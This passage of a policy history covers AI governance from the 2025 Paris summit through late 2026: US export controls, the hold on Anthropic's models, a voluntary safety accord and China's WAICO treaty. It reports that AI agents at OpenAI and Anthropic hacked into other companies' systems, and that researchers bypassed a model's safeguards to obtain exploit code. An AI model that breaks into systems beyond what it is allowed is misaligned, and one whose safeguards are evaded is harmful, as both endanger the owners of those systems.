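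The pledges have had mixed results. Fluidstack abandoned its project, while the planned capacity of the Emirati one has doubled to three gigawatts, according to Energy Connects' *Macron’s G7 Legacy Hangs on Fickle AI Funding and Data Centers* (2026). The article adds that the new French data centres will probably rely on American chips and cloud services, a dependence that Macron often complains about.

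Von der Leyen spoke right after Vance, who did not stay to listen. She launched InvestAI, which aimed to mobilise €200 billion for AI in Europe, mostly from private sources. European companies and investors had promised €150 billion, and the Commission would add €50 billion. The plan includes a €20 billion fund for four "gigafactories", very large computing centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each, where companies and scientists could train the most complex models. According to the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025), the EU's first contribution would come from existing programmes, and public money would reduce the risk for private investors.

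### What China said and launched

Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing led the Chinese delegation. eWeek reported that China presented itself as a cooperative power that would share its advances. According to the Associated Press article *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025), China argues that open-source AI lets the whole world benefit. The argument was well timed because DeepSeek had given China a strong open-weight model to cite. Vance had just described cheap technology from authoritarian states as a trap.

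At the summit, Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, defended open models on safety grounds, saying they can be easier to regulate. Yoshua Bengio, who led the scientific report commissioned at Bletchley Park, disagreed in the same discussion. Silicon UK's *US, UK Refuse To Sign AI Declaration* reports that he thought open models may be easier to exploit, though he accepted that problems in them are easier to spot. Both points can be true, because outsiders can inspect an open-weight model but can also remove its safeguards.

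China also presented the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing universities and research institutes, as its answer to calls for a Chinese AI safety institute. CSIS notes that it works somewhat differently from the American and British institutes, which are government bodies.

### The dispute over safety

Many safety researchers left Paris disappointed. Bengio said that the science required leaders to take major risks "much more seriously" and that the summit had missed this opportunity, according to Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also called it a "missed opportunity". The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, had urged countries not to sign the statement because it was so vague.

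The critics also objected to how France had arranged the event. Organisations gave presentations on security threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around Paris, and the discussion of Bengio's report took place in a back room, according to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from a London defence think tank. Banners in the main hall read "AI Science, not Science Fiction". RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* adds that the official programme did not follow up on the safety frameworks companies had promised in Seoul. CSIS found that many companies had kept the promise but none presented its framework at the event.

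Bouverot replied that France wanted to do both. In French Tech Journal's *Global AI Summit Aims to Bridge Digital Divide and Promote 'AI Biodiversity'*, she said governments should do everything they could to mitigate the risks and also help AI towards good outcomes. But she saw no evidence at the time that AI systems could escape human control, and thought science fiction had some influence on the mood at Bletchley Park. So she and Bengio disagreed about the evidence as well as the agenda.

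Some outsiders shared her view. The Tech Policy Press opinion piece *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* argued that "AI safety" had always suggested human extinction, even when politicians used the phrase for ordinary problems such as disinformation. Tasioulas and colleagues, ethicists at Oxford, also welcomed the move away from the safety label, but thought that governments had missed a chance to agree on governance, a criticism that weakens France's defence. RUSI observed that present-day harms also got little attention in Paris, so the summit did not simply replace distant dangers with current ones.

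### How much of the change came from Trump

France had planned most of the summit's change of subject before Trump took office. Bouverot was using the new name almost four months before the American election, and the Seoul agenda had already gone beyond safety. A working group on governance with 29 states had met for seven months before the summit, according to *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by its chairs, Singh and Verdier. The summit statement was also ready before Vance spoke. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) shows that EU officials circulated the text for adoption on 7 February. Diplomats could have softened it in January to please the new administration, but they kept the words that the Americans reportedly disliked.

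The new Trump administration refused to sign the declaration and openly attacked European rules. Biden's government had signed the main texts at both earlier summits and would probably have signed this one, which committed signatories to less. Trump may also have influenced the size of the investment announcements, since Macron was competing with Stargate.

The *Los Angeles Times* article "JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe" (2025) described a "three-way rift" between the United States, Europe and China. Although the United States did not sign the summit declaration, Macron and Vance both wanted investment, abundant electricity and less regulation. Macron promised to simplify European rules, which the EU later did in part by delaying some of the AI Act. The two differed on whether rules could help the industry. Macron said, "We need these rules for AI to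 move forward," while Vance spoke of regulation mainly as an obstacle.

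## The United States: exporting AI and opposing global rules, 2025 to 2026

Under President Trump, the US government stopped negotiating common rules for AI and began promoting American AI abroad. Its domestic policy was less consistent. Trump abolished Biden's reporting rule in January 2025. In June 2026 an export order led Anthropic to withdraw two new models for almost three weeks, and in December six companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

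### The end of Biden's rules

On his first day in office, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which contained Biden's reporting rule. Three days later he asked his advisers for a plan to maintain American "dominance" in AI.

In his last week in office, Biden had also introduced a rule that rationed advanced AI chips by country. Eighteen close allies could buy freely, while China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes could buy almost none. Roughly 120 others faced a default cap of about 50,000 advanced chips each over three years, half as many as the EU plans for a single gigafactory. The caps applied to 17 of the EU's 27 members, including Poland. The rule also controlled exports of model weights, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

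In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. Officials objected that it burdened American companies and treated dozens of friendly countries as second-class. They kept separate controls on chips for China.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. He complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI continued to test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but Lutnick also told it to guard against unnecessary foreign regulation of American technology.

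The testing even expanded in May 2026, when Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI evaluate new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI already had similar agreements, dating from 2024.

### The AI Action Plan

Trump's advisers published America's AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. It had three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Under the first, agencies were to remove regulations that slowed AI down, encourage open-weight models, and buy language models only from developers who kept them free of ideological bias, a demand Vance had made in Paris. The second was mostly about faster permits for data centres, chip factories and power plants.

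The chapter on diplomacy argues that if American companies do not meet other countries' demand for AI, those countries will turn to America's rivals. It therefore calls for the government to help sell the whole American AI stack, meaning chips, cloud services, models and applications, to allies and partners. It also calls for tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment going to adversaries, and for pressure on allies to adopt the same controls.

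America's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, criticised most existing work on global AI governance, including efforts at the UN, the OECD, the G7 and the G20, for burdensome regulation, vague "codes of conduct" and Chinese influence over surveillance standards. The complaint about codes seems to cover the G7's Hiroshima code, which American officials had helped to write in 2023.

America's AI Action Plan addressed some dangers of frontier AI. It called for CAISI to evaluate the most powerful models for national security risks, and it supported research into how models work and how to control them. But it dropped Biden's aim of pursuing safety together with competitors.

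### How the exports programme works

Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order on the day the plan came out. The order invited consortia led by industry to propose complete packages for export. Each package had to include:

- chips, data storage, networking and cloud services
- systems for preparing data
- AI models
- security measures
- applications for a particular use, such as health care or farming

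A consortium also had to name its target countries, explain who would build and run the data centres, and comply with US export controls. The Commerce Department, together with other agencies, would choose the best proposals. For example, a consortium might offer a foreign health ministry a local data centre with American chips, an American model and an application that helps doctors read X-rays.

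Selected consortia can seek federal loans, loan guarantees, equity investment, political risk insurance, and money for feasibility studies. In February 2026 the administration added a fund at the World Bank and financing at several agencies, including the Export-Import Bank and the International Development Finance Corporation, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Volunteers from a new branch of the Peace Corps will help public services abroad use AI.

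The administration also adjusted the programme to suit governments that want their own AI companies. Under its National Champions Initiative, the Commerce Department will include a partner country's leading AI companies in the American package. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, defined "real AI sovereignty" as owning and using the best technology for the benefit of one's people. He advised governments to seek strategic autonomy without trying to be fully self-sufficient, and said they could keep sensitive data within their borders. His definition leaves out control over the supplier, which became important with the events of June 2026.

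### Pax Silica

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chains for AI, from rare earths and other minerals to semiconductors. Members sign a declaration that is not legally binding. Japan, South Korea and Britain were among the early members.

Tanner and colleagues report that ten more joined at a summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026, bringing the total to 24. The new members were the EU itself, Germany, the Netherlands and Greece; five Latin American countries (Panama, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Chile and Argentina); and Kazakhstan. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement. The Dutch signature matters more than the country's size suggests because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

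At the same summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, which supports a "pro-growth" approach to AI. The US government was therefore willing to seek signatures for an international text on AI when it had chosen the subject and which countries to invite. European governments could join an American coalition on supply chains while keeping the AI Act.

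Funding is modest so far. The State Department's Pax Fund uses money Congress originally approved under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to support semiconductor manufacturing. On 1 July the department invited applications for three agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million each, or at most $150 million in total. The first project is a digital platform to speed up shipments of chips, AI equipment and critical minerals by verifying who sent them and where they came from. It will begin in Panama's ports and may later expand to other members.

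### Executive Order 14409

Trump planned to sign an order on frontier AI on 21 May 2026 but cancelled the signing hours beforehand. BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm, attributes this to objections by David Sacks, Trump's former "AI czar". Trump said he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", meaning America's lead in AI (binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*). He signed a weaker version in private on 2 June. The draft gave the government 90 days to review a model, while the final order gives it up to 30, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft.

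The order's text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a voluntary procedure:

1. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", based on classified tests of its ability to carry out cyberattacks.
2. The developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
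3. The developer and the government together choose those partners, which can use the model early to strengthen critical infrastructure.

The 30 days therefore come before the release to trusted partners, and the public may have to wait longer. The order also states that this part does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for new models.

Trump's order gives officials access to the models themselves, which Biden's compulsory reporting rule did not, but only if the developer agrees. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written for members of Congress, warns of gaps if major developers decline or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. It also describes a shift from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, towards security against cyberattacks.

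Tanner and colleagues found no stated purpose for the 30 days beyond deciding whether a model is covered, and no clear link to CAISI's existing tests. Officials had until 1 August to work out the details. Because the review process was confidential, a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump on 9 September to publish the framework, in a letter released by ARI (2026).

### The hold on Anthropic's models

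Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations for cyber defence.

On Friday 12 June, Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access either model, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and did not explain the security concern in detail. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

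The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that older and weaker models could do the same, and that every model it tested on the exploit could reproduce it. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. The administration blamed Anthropic's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

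As legal grounds, Lutnick cited a 2018 law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on products that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown considered both uses novel. The department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled item, and in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 it had advised companies that remote access to cloud software was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

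The hold ended in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. On 30 June he announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", and Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day. Access to Mythos 5 remained limited to selected organisations.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless programming work more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, faster warnings about misuse, and computing power for joint research. Fox Business noted that it was unclear which of these changes had persuaded officials.

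The US government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first, DW reported. The request was probably hard to refuse, because OpenAI had just seen what the Commerce Department could do to a competitor.

### The Carolina Principles and the G20

The United States held the G20 presidency in 2026. In early September, Lutnick and Kratsios hosted a meeting on AI in North Carolina, where the US government proposed its "Carolina Principles" to the other members' ministers. Before the meeting, a White House official said that the United States would ask the G20 not to create any new institutions for governing AI. Stan (2026) points out in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* that the United States was objecting to bodies that could write rules, whatever the rules might be.

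Canada planned to argue for balancing innovation with public trust and safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia attended in person, and Elon Musk joined by video. Company executives do not usually take part in meetings between governments.

The North Carolina meeting was the first in a series leading to the leaders' summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. The G20 works by consensus, so the United States can keep any proposal for a new institution out of the leaders' text, but it needs China, the EU and Canada to agree before the text can endorse its opposition to such institutions. G20 texts are not binding, though Stan expects governments to cite the wording when they make domestic rules.

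### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

By September 2026 the administration was under pressure to act on safety at home. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% said it would be good to slow AI development. Trump met the companies' leaders on 29 September, five weeks before the congressional elections.

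Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the resulting one-page accord. They agreed to prevent their systems from hacking others and to work with "independent auditors" who would assess whether AI systems behave as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists four layers of protection: technical controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight.

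Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. It has no legal force, but it mentions possible future "laws or regulations". In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) described the accord as industry self-regulation.

A few days later Trump set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, named after the term he had just told federal agencies to use for all AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, shares the leadership, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*. The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report is due around the beginning of February 2027. One of its purposes is to prevent "overregulation", according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent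 'Overregulation'* (2026).

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the task force met the six companies. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, give these deadlines:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
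| 31 December 2026 | Announce how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt basic in-house standards that the controls must meet |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet and check whether the company is keeping to the accord |

The commitments remain voluntary, and the companies have no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company could meet every date in the table before an auditor had examined any model. Microsoft and Amazon, which both signed the Seoul commitments, are not among the six.

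### Disagreements inside the administration

The reversals of 2026 partly reflect a dispute over how far the government should intervene. Sacks had helped stop the May draft of the executive order and treated the September accord as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the accord but called it only "a start". Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) described a month of "zigs and zags" in AI policy.

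The camps overlap, however. Lutnick's department runs the exports programme, and he signed the letter that cut off foreign users, then hosted the G20 meeting against new institutions.

Earlier in 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it refused to allow its models to be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. CEPA, a Washington think tank, saw a pattern in which the government increased its pressure on Anthropic whenever the company declined a request. However, the request to OpenAI makes it less likely that the June hold was only about Anthropic, since officials were worried about the cyber abilities of more than one company's models.

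### Audits at home and no rules abroad

The administration argues against global governance on the grounds that "bureaucracies and centralized control" would slow the spread of AI. Kratsios said that poorer countries were already falling behind and needed hospitals, schools and farms to adopt AI quickly. In this view, each government should choose its own rules, and voluntary cooperation with companies is faster than licensing.

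The accord is compatible with that argument, because the companies pay for the audits and set their own standards, and no foreign government has a say. There is also no contradiction in a country regulating something at home while refusing to let an international body do so.

The June hold is harder to reconcile with it, because the administration imposed a licence requirement without public criteria ten days after promising voluntary cooperation. This was not strictly a legal contradiction, since Trump had ruled out licensing only under his own order and Lutnick relied on older export law. Even Anthropic, which supports a government power to block unsafe models, objected that the process was neither transparent nor fair.

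A national approach also has limited reach. The accord is meant to stop AI systems from breaking into other computers, and such attacks cross borders easily. It covers six American companies and no Chinese ones. CEPA expected Chinese models to match Fable 5's abilities within months, many of them with fewer safeguards, and American export controls cannot restrict access to them. A global body might not work better, but the administration's argument about slow bureaucracies does not address this problem.

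The inconsistency hurt the exports programme most. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, said in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that the programme's strategy was "no longer relevant" to decision makers. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, argued that the hold would make exports harder at a time when other countries already wanted more AI sovereignty. R Street, a free-market think tank, said the hold had signalled that the United States could cut off access at any time without first giving reasons.

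These critics wrote during the hold or shortly after it, before they had sales figures to show whether foreign buyers had turned away. Their point about incentives is still sound, because a ministry that keeps its data at home, as Kratsios suggested, can still lose access to the model that processes it. At the G7 summit in June, Lutnick proposed giving "trusted partners" privileged access to the newest models. That could reassure close allies, but their access would depend on Washington continuing to treat them as trusted.

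## China: a world AI organisation based in Shanghai, 2025 to 2026

The Chinese government proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025 and signed its founding agreement with 28 other countries a year later. American officials were meanwhile asking the G20 not to create new institutions for AI. WAICO's members come mostly from Asia, Africa and the former Soviet Union, and in November 2026 Chinese officials were still preparing to open it.

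### The Global AI Governance Action Plan

Premier Li Qiang presented China's Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, three days after Trump's advisers published America's AI Action Plan. The timing was probably a coincidence, since in January Trump had given his advisers 180 days to produce their plan, and the Shanghai conference takes place every summer. The American National Standards Institute's notice *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025) links the Chinese plan to Xi's 2023 initiative and to China's ambition to shape global rules during a technological contest.

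Trump's advisers wanted to sell complete packages of AI to allies. The Chinese plan, which appears in full in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), is mostly about building and sharing things together. Its 13 points include:

- faster construction of clean power, networks and data centres, with a common standard for computing power
- open-source communities that work across borders
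- a possible global platform for sharing data
- standards for AI's use of energy and water
- joint laboratories, training programmes and datasets for developing countries

The tenth point, on safety, covers risk assessment, testing, stricter management of riskier systems, and shared information and emergency responses when a threat appears. It does not repeat the Bletchley Declaration's warning of catastrophic harm. It proposes platforms where countries would recognise each other's safety assessments, so a developer whose model passed tests in one country might not have to repeat them in another. Governments would first have to agree on how to test, which the Western-led network of safety institutes was trying to do without China.

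The Chinese government wanted the UN to be the "main channel" for global cooperation, and it supported the scientific panel and the global dialogue that the UN was setting up. It had sponsored a UN resolution on capacity-building in 2024. Working through the UN also suits China's interests, because developing countries hold most of the votes in the General Assembly and many of them want help with capacity-building.

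The 2025 document was milder in tone than Xi's 2023 initiative, which had attacked "exclusive groups" and "unilateral coercive measures". It called only for countries to "reduce and remove technology barriers". Li was more direct in his speech, naming a shortage of AI chips as one of the obstacles.

The plan has no legal force. The conference published it as an appeal to "all parties", with no signatories, deadlines, budget or body to check progress. Even a summit declaration names the governments that endorse it. Liu (2025) credited the plan to China and "global partners" in *A new paradigm*, a column for China Daily, but the plan does not name any partners.

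### From Li's proposal to the signing

Li proposed the new organisation in the same speech, as Cao (2025) reported in *China proposes global cooperation body on AI*. Li warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

Xi repeated the proposal on 1 November 2025 at the annual meeting of APEC leaders in Gyeongju, South Korea, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). He said the organisation could make AI a "public good for the international community". Trump had left South Korea before the meeting and sent his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, in his place. Tanner and colleagues describe Xi's appeal as positioning China as a champion of multilateral cooperation on AI.

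The leaders in Gyeongju did not endorse WAICO. They adopted APEC's own AI initiative for 2026 to 2030, which focuses on innovation, skills and infrastructure investment. The United States also accepted this initiative. China therefore had to gather members outside APEC, even though it was due to host the 2026 APEC leaders' meeting in Shenzhen.

In June 2026 the Chinese government said it was speeding up preparations for the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, presented WAICO as an answer to the Global South's call to bridge the digital divide. No country had formally announced that it would join until the treaty was signed, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*.

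Foreign Minister Wang Yi and representatives of 28 other countries signed the agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended. The next day Xi opened the World AI Conference in person for the first time and called the organisation "an important milestone in the history of AI development", as Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported.

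### Who joined

TNW counts 10 African and 12 Asian countries among the 29 founding countries. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) names several of them. So does RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from an association of post-Soviet communications authorities. Eight more countries signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

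| Region | Among the signatories of 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Cameroon, Ethiopia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela | Dominica |

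No G7 or EU country appears in these partial lists, nor does India, which hosted the February 2026 summit. The regional totals allow for only one more founding country outside Asia and Africa, so Western Europe and North America are almost entirely missing. The Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members by 9 November, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026), a Chinese business news report.

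Some members also have ties to the United States or the EU. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, the American supply-chain coalition, three weeks before it signed the WAICO agreement. Serbia and Georgia are candidates for EU membership, which would eventually require them to apply the AI Act. For such governments, joining WAICO may be an easy way to keep several suppliers and sources of help.

WAICO's membership limits what it can do about frontier AI. China is the only known member with several companies near the frontier, and any rules WAICO wrote would not cover American companies, which build most of the leading models.

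### What WAICO is for

The founding agreement creates an independent intergovernmental organisation to promote cooperation on AI and its global governance, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). Its members are to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". RCC lists more specific functions: harmonising technical standards, making different systems work together, and supporting open-source AI.

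Technical standards could become the most important of these. If an African city buys cameras, a data centre and a traffic-control model that all follow one set of standards, it can easily add equipment from other suppliers who follow them, but it may have to replace or convert parts of the system to use anyone else's. If Chinese companies had the most influence over the standards, they would have an advantage in later sales, even without a rule favouring them.

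Chinese officials have published much less about how WAICO will work. Their statements on the signing and ratification do not describe its governing organs, voting rules or budget, or how many countries must ratify the agreement before it takes effect. Without the voting rules, outsiders cannot tell whether the other members could overrule China.

A founding agreement is still a stronger legal instrument than a summit declaration, because it is a treaty that governments have to ratify or accept under their own laws. The Standing Committee of China's legislature ratified the organisation's founding agreement on 6 November 2026, at the meeting described in Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026) reprints the decision, which is one sentence long and contains no reservations.

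China was the first country to ratify. Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month (Kazakov, 2026, *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*). The government's decree requires the foreign ministry to notify the Chinese government, which suggests that China keeps the official record of ratifications.

The foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said in November that China would now push to get the organisation running and would focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South. The July ceremony had therefore founded WAICO politically, but the organisation was not yet operating. Xinhua called it the world's first intergovernmental organisation for AI. That is accurate only if the term is limited to bodies with their own treaty, because Canada, France and other governments had launched the Global Partnership on AI without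 one in 2020.

WAICO is also in some tension with Xi's 2023 call for talks on an AI institution within the UN framework. China Economic Review, citing the Chinese business magazine Caixin, describes WAICO as a push to shape governance outside the UN system. The founding agreement's reference to the purposes of the UN Charter does not make the organisation part of the UN.

Guterres supported WAICO and did not treat it as a rival. He called it a "natural development" of Xi's initiative and said that "every nation needs a seat at the table". His support gave WAICO legitimacy, but the organisation had 38 founding members, whereas all 193 UN member states have a seat in the UN's own dialogue on AI.

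### What China offers its partners

At the July 2026 conference, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years, or 1,000 a year for more than a hundred countries. The training could help ministries and universities that have few specialists, but it will not by itself give those countries an AI industry.

The government also published a plan for international AI cooperation in eight areas, including data, access to computing power and open-source development (Shanghai Municipal Government, *China to step up global cooperation on AI*, 2026). A separate collection of successful AI projects covered more than 20 countries, according to Tanner and colleagues.

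One of China's more concrete offers is MAZU, a system that warns of several kinds of natural disaster. Chinese officials introduced it at the 2025 conference as a contribution to a global early-warning network, with a version for cities, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025* (2025). A flood warning is useful to a poorer country even if its government disagrees with China about everything else.

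### Open-weight models as foreign policy

China's most useful offer may be its open-weight models. A ministry or company abroad can download such a model, run it in its own data centre without paying a fee for each question, adapt it to a local language and keep its data at home. The supplier cannot switch off a copy the user has already downloaded, which became a strong selling point after Anthropic had to withdraw two models worldwide in June 2026.

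At the 2026 conference a speaker said that China would "provide open-source, high-performance large models to the world", according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI integration, wider use will empower industries* (2026). The week before, Chinese diplomats at the UN had presented the country's cheap open models as a public good that could reduce inequality, according to TNW, citing Reuters.

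Companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba also have commercial reasons to release open models. Free models attract developers, who may later buy cloud services, and they reach customers who would not send their data to a Chinese server. The Chinese government benefits from these releases without having to pay for each one. But whether it can keep its promise depends on the companies' business plans, and Alibaba has already kept some of its strongest models closed.

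Open weights do not make a country fully independent, because it still needs chips, electricity and engineers, and it depends on the developer for the next version. China's 2025 action plan supports the free flow only of "non-sensitive" technology, so the government could decide that a future model with strong cyber or biological abilities was too sensitive to share.

### China's rules at home

China's domestic rules offer some evidence of how seriously its government takes AI risks. The oldest and strictest part of these rules is the registration system in the 2023 rules on generative AI. By the end of 2024, the Cyberspace Administration had registered 302 services, 238 of them that year.

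Under a technical standard from February 2024, companies should prepare at least 2,000 questions to test a model for 31 risks, from content that violates "core socialist values" to discrimination and breaches of privacy. They then test the model on a sample of at least 1,000 of these questions, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a third set that it should answer. The third set includes questions about China's politics and history, and it prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses everything.

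Since September 2025 companies have also had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video, both with a label that people can see or hear and with a hidden one in the file's metadata. Social media platforms check uploads for the hidden label and, if they find it, tell users that AI made the content. If they find only other signs of AI, they label it as suspected AI content. The labels help people to recognise deepfakes, and the metadata helps the authorities to trace content to the service that produced it.

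The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a Chinese national standards committee published in 2024 and revised in September 2025, addresses more extreme dangers. The first version warned that AI might one day copy itself, acquire resources and try to take control from humans. The second made preventing loss of control a guiding principle and warned that open models can spread their defects and make it easier for criminals to build malicious versions. The framework is advisory, so companies face no penalty for ignoring it.

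China's legislature added AI to the Cybersecurity Law in amendments that took effect on 1 January 2026. A new article commits the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure and to improving ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. It gives regulators a legal basis for later rules but sets no specific tests for developers. The government had planned a comprehensive AI law but left it out of its 2025 legislative programme.

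The binding rules therefore mostly cover what AI services show the public, while the government handles the dangers of frontier AI mainly through guidance. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Tencent, also signed voluntary commitments on safety testing and transparency under a Chinese industry alliance. Most of them had not signed the similar commitments in Seoul.

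In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave DeepSeek and Zhipu AI each an F for safety, while no American company did better than a C+. The institute acknowledged that its criteria rewarded self-regulation and public disclosure, which are less common in China, partly because companies there already have to follow government rules.

### Critics and defenders

Critics of China's diplomacy point out that its plans contain few commitments. This is true of the 2025 action plan, and published descriptions of WAICO mention no duty to test frontier models or share results. But most summit declarations also contain few commitments, and China has at least ratified a treaty.

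A related objection is that China mainly wants to look responsible while the United States refuses to cooperate. An Asian diplomat told Reuters that China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries" and had been "making inroads" in Southeast Asia through capacity-building, which suggests that its help has been real enough to win influence. Tanner and colleagues think China wants to build alternative institutions for AI governance. Poorer countries may gain from China's efforts and still become dependent on its technology, just as buyers of the American AI stack may become dependent on the United States.

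Some direct evidence supports the charge that China exports censorship. In September 2025 CAISI tested DeepSeek's models and found that they repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as American models did. CAISI has a mandate to support American industry, so it is not a neutral judge, but the finding fits what Chinese law requires of public AI services. Users can partly correct the problem by retraining the models. In early 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions it had avoided, such as those about the Tiananmen Square massacre. A small ministry might lack the staff to do this, or might prefer the censored version.

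Chinese officials reply that AI should not belong to a few rich countries and that WAICO is open to everyone. Guo said that China welcomed more members and had shown its sincerity by ratifying early. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised China's leadership and said WAICO could become a leading institution, though his country is a founding member.

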